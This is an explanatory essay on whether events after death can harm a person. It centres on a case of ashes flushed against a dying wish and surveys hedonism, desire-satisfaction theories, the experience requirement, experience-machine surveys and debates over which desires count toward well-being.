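# Posthumous Interests and Desires Satisfied Without Being Experienced

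## What is a posthumous interest?

A posthumous interest is a stake that a person has in what happens after their death. Most people have a few, such as an interest in what becomes of their body, what others will say about them, how their children fare, or whether someone finishes their work. Philosophers disagree about whether events after a death can be good or bad for the person who cared about them, and one case illustrates most of this disagreement. Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after she dies, her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. The case comes from David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), which argues that an act done after a person's death can harm that person. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) uses the case to set out the reasoning behind that view.

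Ted may have broken a promise, and if Alice's friends find out, their distress is bad too. But suppose that Alice died trusting him and that nobody ever learns what he did. We can still ask whether the flushing was bad for Alice herself. The answer matters because, as *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood 2025) points out, the most familiar way to wrong people is to harm them. So anyone who thinks it wrong to ignore a will, or to take organs from the dead against their wishes, has a reason to ask whether such acts harm the person who died.

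Observers disagree about whether people ordinarily think an event after your death can benefit or harm you. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, are inclined to say no. But *Posthumous harms*, a book chapter, starts from the observation that many people regard breaking a deathbed promise or abusing a corpse as an evil done to the dead person. Both could be right, because people tend to answer no to the abstract question but lean toward yes when they consider a story like Alice's.

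### What "good for Alice" means

The question here concerns what philosophers call well-being, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the recipients, but it is still an open question whether it was good for the donor. Similarly, Ted's act could be disrespectful and wrong without making Alice's life go worse for her.

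Well-being, in this sense, covers only what is good in itself for a person. Wealth is valuable as a means to other things, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses it as an example of a merely instrumental good. Aspirin is good for people with headaches because it ends the headache. Ted's act has no such effects on Alice, since it causes her no pain and deprives her of no pleasure. If it is still bad for her, that must be because it is part of something that is bad in itself for her, such as not getting what she wanted.

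A little arithmetic makes the problem sharper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out what it describes as the most widely accepted account of a person's interests, comparativism. Take someone's actual life and add up everything in it that is good in itself for that person, minus everything that is bad in itself. Do the same for the life the person would have had if some event had never happened. The difference is what the event was worth to the person:

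value of event E for person S = (value of S's life with E) − (value of S's life without E)

The entry's example is a cup of coffee. With made-up numbers, a life that includes an hour of savouring the coffee is worth 100 to the drinker and the same life without the coffee is worth 90, so drinking it was worth 10. An event is against someone's interests when their life is worth less to them with it than without it.

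Alice's life in the world where Ted flushes the ashes is the same, up to her death, as her life in the world where he carries them up the mountain. Even her thoughts about the mountain are the same. Ted's act was against her interests only if two such lives can differ in how good they are for her. That depends on what makes a life good for the person who lives it.

### Three theories of well-being

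Most discussions sort the answers into the three kinds that Derek Parfit listed in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Even *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which argues against the scheme, says it is now standard.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are in themselves good or bad for a person. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, their value depends on how long they last and how intense they are. If hedonism is true, Ted did Alice no harm. Her two possible lives contain the same pleasures and pains, so subtracting the value of one from the other gives zero. The same goes for anything else anyone does after her death.

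Heathwood mentions an odd exception in a footnote. Fred Feldman has described a modified hedonism on which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether what the person is pleased about is true. Suppose Alice spent her last weeks taking pleasure in the thought that her ashes would lie on the mountain. On Feldman's version, Ted's act lowers the value of that pleasure without changing how it felt. Pure hedonism still rules out posthumous harm, but a hedonist who makes a pleasure's value depend even partly on truth may have to accept that Ted harmed Alice.

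Desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that what they want is the case, whether or not they know it. On its simplest version, Ted harmed Alice. Asker gives the underlying principle, which is that an event harms a person if the person wants some proposition to be true and the event makes it false. Alice wanted her ashes to be scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, and Ted made sure they weren't.

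In this theory, a desire is satisfied when what is desired is the case, and frustrated when it is not. Satisfaction in ordinary talk is a feeling, but the sense here is closer to that of an applicant satisfying the conditions of a loan. In Asker's example, a desire that Charlie empty the litter box tomorrow is satisfied if Charlie empties it then. Heathwood states in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on standard versions of the theory, the person need not know that the desired thing has happened or feel anything about it.

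So a person can feel satisfied without her desire being satisfied, and her desire can be satisfied without her feeling anything. Alice may have died contented, sure that Ted would climb the mountain, though her desire was going to be frustrated. Had Ted climbed it, her desire would have been satisfied, but she would have felt nothing because she was dead. Boonin opens his book with a real case of this second kind, which Timmerman (2022) retells in *David Boonin*. The abstract expressionist painter Clyfford Still worked for most of his life to have his art either kept together in a single museum or locked away from the public. About thirty years after his death, he got his wish for some 2,400 works. Boonin thinks this was good for Still. That may sound absurd if we expect Still to have been pleased at some moment, but the theory doesn't require that.

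One reason to accept a desire theory despite this consequence is that it seems hard to benefit people by giving them things they don't care about and never will. Wanting something is the plainest way of caring about it, which suggests a tie between what is good for people and what they want. The theory also owes some of its popularity to economics. Pleasure is difficult to measure, whereas choices can be observed, and in the twentieth century economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Neither consideration was developed with the dead in mind. Posthumous harm is a by-product of defining satisfaction by the state of the world, and many desire theorists have since looked for ways to limit which desires count.

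You can accept the theory's conclusion about Alice without accepting the whole theory. Asker stresses that the principle gives a sufficient condition for harm. It allows that pleasure, friendship or anything else may matter too, and requires only that frustrating some desires, including Alice's, makes a life go worse.

The remaining family is objective list theory, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. What this implies about Alice depends on the list. Heathwood shows that even an innocent-looking entry can make events after death bad for someone. Suppose knowledge is on the list of goods and false belief on the list of bads, and the actor Christopher Walken dies believing that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life contained one more false belief, and so one more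 bad thing, because of something that happened after he died. The same is true of Alice, who died believing that Ted would scatter her ashes.

But this doesn't seem to capture what happened to her, because it puts the flushing of her ashes on a par with a wrong guess about the Oscars. A list theorist can do better by adding dishonour or degradation to the list of bads, or by simply adding frustrated desire, in which case the list theorist and the desire theorist agree about Alice and differ over other things. On a list containing only enjoyable activity and the company of friends, she has no complaint against Ted.

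Hybrid theories do not fit neatly into any of the three families. They hold that certain things have value independent of pleasure and desire, but are good for a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Events after her death may be good for her if wanting them is enough, but not if she must enjoy them.

Heathwood doubts that we can decide Alice's case by working out the true theory of well-being and then applying it. There is no consensus on which theory is true, and people's reactions to cases like hers are part of the evidence for choosing among theories. Ben Bramble has defended hedonism partly because it rules out posthumous harm. Boonin argues in the other direction, from the claim that people can suffer harms they never feel to a desire-based principle, and from there to harm after death. Timmerman, an admiring reviewer, thinks Boonin's case will mostly persuade people who already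 lean towards desire satisfaction. The three theories alone seem unable to settle the question about Alice, though they show what a person has to give up to answer yes or no.

### Harm after death and the harm of dying

Whether Ted harmed Alice is a separate question from whether dying harmed her. The usual explanation of how death can be bad for the person who dies is that it deprives them of good things more life would have held. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on death, Hilda dies at 25, after a life worth 250 in invented units of pleasure minus pain. Had she lived, she would have had another 25 years worth 250 and then five years of mostly suffering worth −50, bringing her lifetime total to 450. Her death therefore deprived her of 200 units.

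Every number in that sum stands for pleasure or pain, so a hedonist can accept the result and still hold that nothing anyone does with Hilda's remains makes any difference to her. Heathwood calls this combination coherent, and it plainly is. Yet the chapter *Posthumous harms* reports that many philosophers think the two puzzles must be answered the same way. They understandably might, because death and the flushing of the ashes both raise the problem of the missing subject, which is that once the bad thing has happened, nobody is left for it to be bad for. But the deprivation account can explain why death is bad for Hilda, since it takes away the thirty years she would otherwise have had. The account has no similar answer for Alice, because Ted took no time from her.

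In a 1991 paper, Feldman suggested that it might be impossible to harm people when they no longer exist, yet possible for something bad for them to happen then. This makes sense if harming someone means making that person worse off than before, as some writers hold, because Alice has no condition after her death to compare with her earlier one. Comparativism does not rely on a before-and-after comparison, because it compares a person's whole life with another life that the person might have had. Heathwood advises against getting hung up on the word "harm". Even if the ordinary concept of harm excluded the dead, one could still ask whether Ted's act was bad for Alice, and that question would be just as interesting and important.

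The puzzle also depends on what one thinks death is. If Alice survives in heaven and can see the bathroom, Ted may have upset her, which raises no special philosophical problem. Writers on posthumous harm therefore usually assume that there is no afterlife, and Heathwood assumes something stronger, that people cease to exist altogether at death. Feldman disputes the stronger claim, holding that people can go on existing for a while as corpses. His view would supply a subject for some posthumous harms, such as the mistreatment of a body in a morgue, but not in Alice's case, because her corpse was already ash when Ted acted.

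Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that things seem to be good or bad for the dead much as they can be for living people who are unaware of them, though he went on to allow such things only a slight effect on the dead. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, held that "good and evil imply awareness" and that death, which ends awareness, is nothing to us. In *Death* (1970), Nagel reopened the question by attacking the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, and described a broken deathbed promise as an injury to the dead man. Heathwood thinks Joel Feinberg's 1974 paper on the rights of animals and unborn generations may contain the first extended discussion of posthumous harm in Western philosophy. Ten years later Feinberg, in *Harm to Others*, and George Pitcher, in "The Misfortunes of the Dead", argued that the victim of such a harm is the person who was once alive.

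## Can something you never experience be good or bad for you?

Ted could argue that Alice never felt any effect of what he did, so it can't have been bad for her. This defence relies on the experience requirement, a name that comes from James Griffin's book *Well-Being* (1986). As Heathwood states it, an event can be good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. An event affects someone's experience, in this sense, if their experience would have been different had the event not happened.

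Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, states the requirement as the claim that two people's levels of well-being can differ only if their experiences feel different. If this is true and two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, from birth to death, then neither is better than the other for the person who lives it. Alice's two possible lives feel the same in this way.

Hedonists have to accept the experience requirement, and so does anyone else who thinks that only experiences are good or bad in themselves for a person. *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins 2016) uses the name for a looser claim, that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it enters that person's experience. Someone who thinks that friendship is good in itself but benefits only people who know they have it can accept Hawkins's version. They cannot accept the version that Heathwood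 and Lin state, because on their view a life with true friends could be better than a life with false ones that feels exactly the same. On either version, nothing Ted did was bad for Alice.

Heathwood regards the following as the most important argument for posthumous harm:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on that person's experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for that person.
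3. Therefore, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for that person.

The first premise is that the experience requirement is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to defend the requirement or explain why harm that isn't experienced is possible during life but not after death.

### Betrayal, libel and deceit

In "Death", Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. The view that what you don't know can't hurt you implies that none of this is a misfortune for him so long as he doesn't suffer as a result, which Nagel found implausible. In the same passage he also considers an executor who ignores a dead man's will, and a writer whom everyone wrongly believes, after his death, to have stolen his brother's work.

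Feinberg imagines that someone spreads a libellous description of him among a group whose good opinion he cherishes, and that he never finds out. He believes that this injures him, because he has an interest in a good reputation as such, in addition to his interest in avoiding embarrassment and loss of income.

Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that being unaware of an event differs from being unaffected by it. The people who heard the libel might stop inviting Feinberg to dinner, or pass him over for a job. He would feel the loneliness and the lack of money without learning their cause, and someone who accepts the experience requirement could agree that the libel had harmed him. A case meant to resemble harm after death needs a victim whose experience the event never affects.

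Feinberg's story doesn't meet this standard as he tells it, since he specifies only that he never learns of the libel. We could repair it by supposing that the group lives abroad and would never have had any dealings with him. Nagel's story comes closer, because the man doesn't suffer. But false friends may be duller company than true friends would have been, and missing a pleasure changes your experience even if you don't know what you are missing. So Heathwood also assumes that the betrayal never affects the man's experience.

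Shelly Kagan's case of the deceived businessman has that assumption built in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a successful man who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version of his life, everyone is deceiving him for personal gain, but it feels exactly the same to him. The two lives contain the same amount of pleasure, yet the honest one seems better for him. Kultgen's distinction does not undermine this case. The case also closely matches Alice's situation, except that the businessman is alive while the deceit goes on.

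### The experience machine

The most famous case against the requirement comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you desired. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you thought and felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You wouldn't remember having plugged in. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

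Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into an "experience machine" that could give them any experiences they wanted. If experience were all that mattered to well-being, the machine would offer the best life anyone could have, so refusing suggests that something else matters. For decades, ethics textbooks treated this argument as a decisive objection to hedonism.

But Nozick's question does not isolate the experience requirement, because life in the machine would feel very different from the life you have now. It is also a question about what people would choose, and people choose for many reasons other than their own good. Hawkins would refuse to plug in because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she'd want to know this whether or not knowing was good for her. So her refusal would not settle whether ignorance made her worse off. People may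 also refuse because of status quo bias, a reluctance to give up what they already have.

Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now unplug and return to real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when De Brigard told them nothing about what it would be like, 13% when he told them they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. Each version of the experiment had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

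De Brigard explains the results by saying that people prefer to keep the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still appeals to this status quo bias, along with risk aversion. The results do suggest that many people don't care enough about contact with reality to give up everything familiar for it. They are much weaker evidence about hedonism. Hawkins notes that the machine life in these stories was only the ordinary mixture of good and bad that the students had known so far, so a hedonist had no special reason to expect them to stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the preference for reality look as if it had collapsed, because it cites only the 13% figure, which comes from the version in which reality was a prison.

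Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He first gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, and only 16% were willing to plug in. About a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He then gave 82 people a story about a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked people to leave aside the effects on everyone else and say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself", and 54.5% chose the machine.

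Weijers's conference slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) break this shift into steps. Removing distracting details from Nozick's story raised the share of people choosing the machine by about 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added about 12 points, and so did giving the stranger a past divided between reality and the machine. Even if the last two changes both worked by weakening status quo bias, the bias would account for around 24 of the 40 points.

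Rowland (2017) raises a more basic problem with the Boris story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. The machine offers Boris much more pleasure than reality does, so people might choose it for him even if they think reality is good in itself, because they think so much extra pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's students fit this pattern, since they were much keener to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. About 45% of Weijers's respondents still picked the less enjoyable life as the best one for Boris, which no hedonist would do.

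Later surveys show how much the answers depend on the details of the scenario. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. But the pill changes how people feel about the world without cutting them off from it, so it tests a different trade-off.

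In his 2018 surveys, Weijers tested whether people's reluctance had more to do with losing their friends and relatives than with losing reality. He recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and asked them to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Of the 140 people he asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. So relationships seem to affect these answers a great deal. But the change also makes staying behind lonelier, and a hedonist would expect more people to plug in for that reason alone.

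These experiments undermine the argument from people's refusal to plug in. The share willing to enter the machine ranges from 16% to 42% across broadly similar offers, and status quo bias is only one of several plausible explanations for the refusals. The results don't show that the experience requirement is true, because most of the surveys compared lives that differed in how pleasant they were.

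### Comparing lives that feel the same

In *How To Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2016) recommends using the machine to compare two lives that feel exactly alike and ask whether one is better for the person living it, rather than to ask who would plug in. Hawkins, adapting an example from Roger Crisp, describes twin girls, Molly and Polly. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Neuropsychologists take Polly at birth and connect her to a machine that gives her experiences matching Molly's moment for moment. She also dies contented at 100, never having suspected anything. If Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly, then the experience requirement is false.

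Nobody in this story has to make a choice, so status quo bias and fears about faulty machinery can have little effect on how people judge it. Rowland tested a similar comparison by rewriting the Boris story so that Boris's two possible lives would be equally long and happy. Of 81 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

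The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland's survey has a serious flaw because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference which life Boris chose. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. The missing option should make us cautious about the exact figure, but it probably doesn't explain a majority that large.

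Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, object to the method. If two lives feel the same and only one contains contact with reality, even someone nearly certain that hedonism is true should choose the life with that contact, because they give up nothing and the contact might turn out to be worth something. *The freebie problem* (2018) makes a similar complaint about thought experiments of this kind. The objection seems right about choices, and Rowland framed his question as a choice. It has less force against the judgement that Molly's life was better than Polly's, because a person who is only hedging has no reason to make that judgement.

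Another explanation, from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, is that we confuse moral value with well-being. Molly did things for other people and Polly did nothing for anyone, so we admire Molly's life more and say that it went better for her. This may account for some of the reaction to the twins, but it works less well for the businessman, who could be equally kind and hard-working in both his lives.

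If Polly's life was worse, Hawkins sees two possible explanations. One is that the facts of her life were not as she wanted, since she wanted to visit Japan and only had experiences like those of a visit. The other is that she knew almost nothing about her own situation. These explanations have different implications when a person's wish comes true without the person ever learning of it, as happened to Clyfford Still. A desire theorist counts that as a benefit. On a theory that values only knowledge, the person is no better off than if the wish had been frustrated without their knowing. So a person can reject the experience requirement because of Polly and yet doubt that Still gained anything when his museum opened.

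### The case for the requirement

Kagan also gave the requirement its best-known defence. He asked how something could really benefit a person if it never touches or alters her. He was relying on the principle that whatever benefits a person must involve her intrinsic properties, the features she has in herself, apart from her relations to other things. A woman whose sister gives birth on another continent becomes an aunt at that moment, but her intrinsic properties do not change. Kagan found the principle overwhelmingly plausible, though he admitted he had no argument for it.

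Christopher Belshaw similarly holds that people suffer harm only if they undergo some adverse intrinsic change or miss out on some beneficial one. Undiscovered betrayal and slander change only a person's relations to others, so, except in contrived cases, they do no harm. The same goes for events after death. Belshaw accepts that dying harms us, since it brings about an adverse change within the person. He also accepts that later events can thwart a dead person's interests, but denies that this amounts to harm.

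Belshaw's condition differs slightly from the experience requirement, because a body can change without its owner feeling anything, but both support Ted. Lin's reply to Kagan also applies to Belshaw. The principle about intrinsic properties is no more plausible than the conclusion, and too close to it to persuade anyone who doubts it. Those who think the businessman's honest life was better for him already believe that his relations to other people matter. Belshaw could insist that "harm" applies only to inner changes, but that wouldn't answer Heathwood's question of whether the deceit was bad for the man. This leaves a general principle in conflict with a judgement about a case. Since Kagan offers no argument for the principle, the judgement about his businessman seems more convincing.

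A newer argument starts from the question of which things have a welfare at all. Nothing goes well or badly for a rock, and a natural explanation is that rocks can't feel anything. *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* claims that all and only sentient beings have a welfare, and argues that opponents of the experience requirement struggle to explain why. If a sentient being can become better off without any change in how it feels, it is unclear why a being that feels nothing couldn't become better off too.

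Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, uses companies to illustrate the difficulty. People say companies want things, and some philosophers think this is literally true. If they are right, and getting what you want is good for you, things can go well or badly for Samsung, which is hard to believe.

Lin considers this the most promising argument for the requirement but thinks it fails, because some goods may be available only to sentient beings without depending entirely on what they feel. For example, wanting something, in the sense that matters for well-being, may consist partly in feeling a certain way about it, such as finding the prospect attractive. Samsung has no feelings, so it has no desires of this kind. Alice did, and whether her desire was satisfied depended on what Ted did with the ashes. If well-being consists in satisfying felt desires, then only sentient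 beings have well-being, but two of them who feel exactly the same can still differ in how well off they are.

Not every opponent of the requirement can give this reply. If knowledge is good in itself, and a being without feelings can know things, then an objective list theorist has to claim that only sentient beings benefit from knowledge. Lin calls that claim "implausible and ad hoc". Veit disagrees in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, arguing that a being must have the capacity to feel in order to benefit from anything, but needn't feel each benefit. For Veit, a plant's health may be a good, but there is nobody for it to be good for. Veit adds that people who hold this view can accept that desires satisfied during sleep, or even after death, contribute to a person's well-being.

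Mogensen doubts Lin's reply for a different reason. The relevant kind of desire may require emotion, but emotions might occur without consciousness, so a being that isn't conscious might still have a well-being. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't establish the experience requirement, though it seems to bear on which alternative to it we should choose.

Ben Bramble defends the requirement by pointing to Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson and the singer Nick Drake, who had unfortunate lives and became enormously successful after they died. He argues that if this success had benefited them, their lives would not have been so bad after all, but they plainly were that bad. He concludes that nothing after death benefits anyone, and takes this as support for hedonism. Lin has two answers. Perhaps the success did benefit them a little, but people's desires about what happens after their death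 are too weak for the benefit to make up for a miserable life. Or perhaps events after death count for nothing, not because they go unexperienced but because an event can directly affect how well a life goes only if it happens during that life.

### From unfelt harm to harm after death

Lin's suggestion about events during a life also shows that rejecting the experience requirement isn't enough to establish posthumous harm. Someone who accepts the suggestion can say that the deceit was bad for the businessman and that Polly's life was worse than Molly's, but that Ted did nothing bad to Alice.

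The experience requirement may be some people's only reason for denying that the dead can be harmed. Feinberg observed that the law rarely treats the dead as having interests that defamation could injure, and he put this down to the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. People who rely on that maxim alone should change their minds about the dead once they accept that living people can be harmed by things they never find out about.

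Others will point to differences between the businessman and Alice, such as that he might have found out and she could not have. That difference seems fairly easy to remove, since we can imagine someone who guards the secret kept from him and would stop him if he ever came close to discovering it. John Martin Fischer has strengthened Nagel's betrayal case in response to this kind of worry. *Death does not harm the one who dies* argues that even the strengthened case is a poor analogy for death.

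The businessman exists while his family and colleagues deceive him, but Alice, if death is the end of her, did not exist when Ted flushed the ashes. This difference is harder to remove. Many philosophers accept the existence requirement that nothing can be intrinsically bad for a person at a time when that person doesn't exist. Someone can accept this requirement along with every unfelt harm in this section, and so still hold that Ted's act was not bad for Alice.

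## Which desires make a difference to a person's life?

If Ted harmed Alice simply by frustrating one of her desires, then anything else that frustrated one of her desires harmed her too. A drought on another continent would have harmed her if she had once hoped for rain there. That seems wrong, and avoiding that conclusion requires saying which desires count.

The simplest version of the theory counts all of them. Philosophers call it the unrestricted theory:

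S benefits from p if S desires that p, and p is the case.

Lukas (2010) defends this theory in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*. On this account, a satisfied desire adds its strength to the value of a person's life, a frustrated one subtracts its strength, and the value of the life is the total. Suppose Alice's wish had a strength of 8. If Ted carries the ashes up the mountain, the wish adds 8 to the value of her life, and if he flushes them it subtracts 8. Flushing them therefore harms her by 16, the difference between the two outcomes.

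On the "combo view" of desire satisfaction, what is good for a person is the combination of wanting something and its being the case. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (2018) distinguishes this from the "object view", on which the thing wanted is itself good for the person. The combo view gives Lukas a reply to Kagan's principle that benefits must involve a person's intrinsic properties. Suppose a man wants the total number of atoms to be prime, and two worlds differ by one distant atom, so that the total is prime in only one of them. His body and mind are the same in both worlds. But a full account of his life would include whether what he wanted was the case, just as it would include where he lived, so his life differs between the worlds even though his intrinsic properties don't. This shows that the theory is coherent, but it doesn't make it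 much easier to believe that the atom benefited him.

### The stranger on the train

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gave the best-known objection to the unrestricted theory. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. The unrestricted theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible enough to reject the theory.

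Philosophers call a desire remote when what the person wants seems too far from their own life to benefit them. Kagan's example is the wish that the number of atoms in the universe be prime. Lukas adds wishes that people in the 29th century flourish and that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. Griffin pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci wanted human beings to fly, and that the Wright brothers fulfilled his desire centuries later. Griffin took having to include the desires of the dead as a sign that the theory had gone wrong.

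A common way to repair desire theories is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. This may exclude the wish about Napoleon, which a person might drop on reflection. But Griffin saw that it doesn't exclude the other examples. You can know all about a stranger's illness and still want them cured, and Leonardo's desire was well informed.

The person who wishes the stranger well (the passenger) never learns what happened, and neither does Alice. But Alice's wish concerned her own remains, and she had asked someone to carry it out. So whether a restriction on desires protects Ted depends on why it excludes the passenger's wish.

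### Desires about one's own life

Parfit suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. He illustrates it with a parent in exile who can never get news of his children. If he only wants their lives to go well and an avalanche kills one of them, that isn't bad for him, because his desire was about the child. But suppose he strongly wanted to be a successful parent and worked hard to raise them well. One of them turns out to be unemployable because of the education he chose, and another becomes a petty thief. He has failed at something that mattered greatly to him, and this is bad for him even though he never finds out.

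Parfit then supposes that the children's lives go wrong only after their father has died. If asked, the father would say he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent. Parfit thinks death only guarantees that the father will never know, and we had already agreed that his not knowing made no difference. This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts that the exile is harmed but denies that the dead can be, merely because they are ignorant of what happens. It has less force against the existence requirement, on which death matters because it ends the person's existence as well as his chance of finding out.

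It is hard to say what makes a desire about your own life. The passenger could want to live in a world in which the stranger recovers, and that sounds like a desire about the passenger's life. Parfit answers with the idea of a "Cambridge change", a change only in what people can truly say about something. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut a cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. In the same way, the stranger's recovery isn't really an event in the passenger's life, however we phrase the desire. Lukas doubts that anyone can turn this into a plausible general test. Alice's wish is one of the hard cases, since it concerns her body but nothing she did or underwent while alive.

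Mark Overvold drew the line much more exactly in 1980, while working on the problem of self-sacrifice. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* explains that, in his view, people who sacrifice themselves act voluntarily and expect to lose well-being by it. This is impossible if what is best for you is whatever you most want, because whatever you do voluntarily is what you most want to do. Overvold therefore counted only desires for things that can be true at a given time only if you exist at that time. A desire to finish a marathon passes this test, but the passenger's desire fails it because the stranger could recover whether or not the passenger was alive.

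Alice's wish fails too, as Overvold intended. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, reports that Overvold wanted a theory without posthumous benefit and harm. Heathwood objects that neither Overvold's restriction nor Parfit's can explain why it is good for a devoted fan when their team wins. The team could have won without the fan, and the victory isn't about the fan's life. A more serious case is a mother who wants her sick child to get better. The child could recover even if she were dead, so Overvold's test implies that satisfying this desire doesn't benefit her, though she may still gain from her relief. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, also found the restriction counterintuitive, but he later rejected desire theories altogether.

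Self-sacrifice doesn't clearly require the restriction either. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) imagines that you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people. You do what you most want, but you lose the chance to satisfy all the desires you would have satisfied in the rest of your life. So you still make a sacrifice on a theory that adds up satisfied desires over a lifetime.

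### Wanting something and being drawn to it

Small sacrifices are harder to explain in this way. In another of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so your friend will take it. You keep craving it all evening but never regret your choice. You got what you most wanted, and you lost no future satisfactions, yet you seem to have acted against your own interest.

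Heathwood explains this by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to bring about, so you wanted your friend to have the pizza. In the other sense, you want only what genuinely attracts you, and you were attracted to eating it yourself. Heathwood argues that only desires of genuine attraction affect well-being. The distinction also applies to Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but gets nothing out of it. Turning on a radio satisfies his desire in the behavioural sense but does him no good.

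Parfit described a case in which someone makes you addicted to a drug. You wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for it, which you can always satisfy, and neither the desire nor the drug feels pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction improves your life. Parfit proposed counting only "global" preferences, which are about your life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. On that view, the addiction doesn't improve your life, because you would rather not be an addict. Heathwood replies that a drug you feel no attraction to doesn't benefit you, but a harmless one you came to love would be more like a new hobby.

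A defective desire is one that it would not be good for the person to satisfy. Heathwood notes that quite a few writers regard such desires as a decisive objection to theories based on people's actual desires. Some cases are easy to explain. If you are thirsty and drink from a polluted river, satisfying your thirst is good in itself, but the illness that follows frustrates many more desires.

Pointless desires are a harder case. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit adds that he could instead have made great progress in mathematics. Even the Success Theory implies that counting grass could be better for him, and Heathwood's restriction could imply the same if the man really loves it. Pointlessness is a different fault from remoteness, because counting grass is central to this man's life, while the flourishing of people in the 29th century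 is remote from us but hardly pointless. If we object to pointless desires, we have a reason to think that the worth of what we want matters too, as hybrid theories hold.

Heathwood says that the distinction between the two senses of "want" isn't meant to solve the problem of remote desires, and it doesn't, because the passenger was genuinely moved by the stranger's situation and Alice presumably loved the thought of the mountain. But the restriction does exclude some wishes about events after death. A man who leaves money to his old college purely out of duty, without caring what becomes of it, loses nothing if his executor ignores the bequest.

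### Aims and achievements

Perhaps the passenger felt strongly enough but did too little for his wish to make a difference to his life. Griffin contrasted his wish that a stranger succeed with his wish that his own children prosper. The first never became one of his aims, while the second was one of his "central ends", on which the success of his life depended. T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about wanting a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. Whether it does normally has nothing to do with your well-being, but it might if you were an astronomer who had devoted your life to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

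Lukas shows that a strong desire isn't enough to make something a central end, since he intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit and this isn't one of his ends. He finds it more promising to say that a central end is something a person intensely wants to bring about and acts on. But he then changes the train story so that the passenger makes the stranger's cure his goal, says some encouraging words and sets off to enrol in medical school, where he chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years later the stranger remembers his words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes the medicine and recovers. Lukas sees no reason to think that this recovery is good for the passenger if the original one wasn't. The passenger doesn't learn of the recovery in either story, and it doesn't affect what he does or feels.

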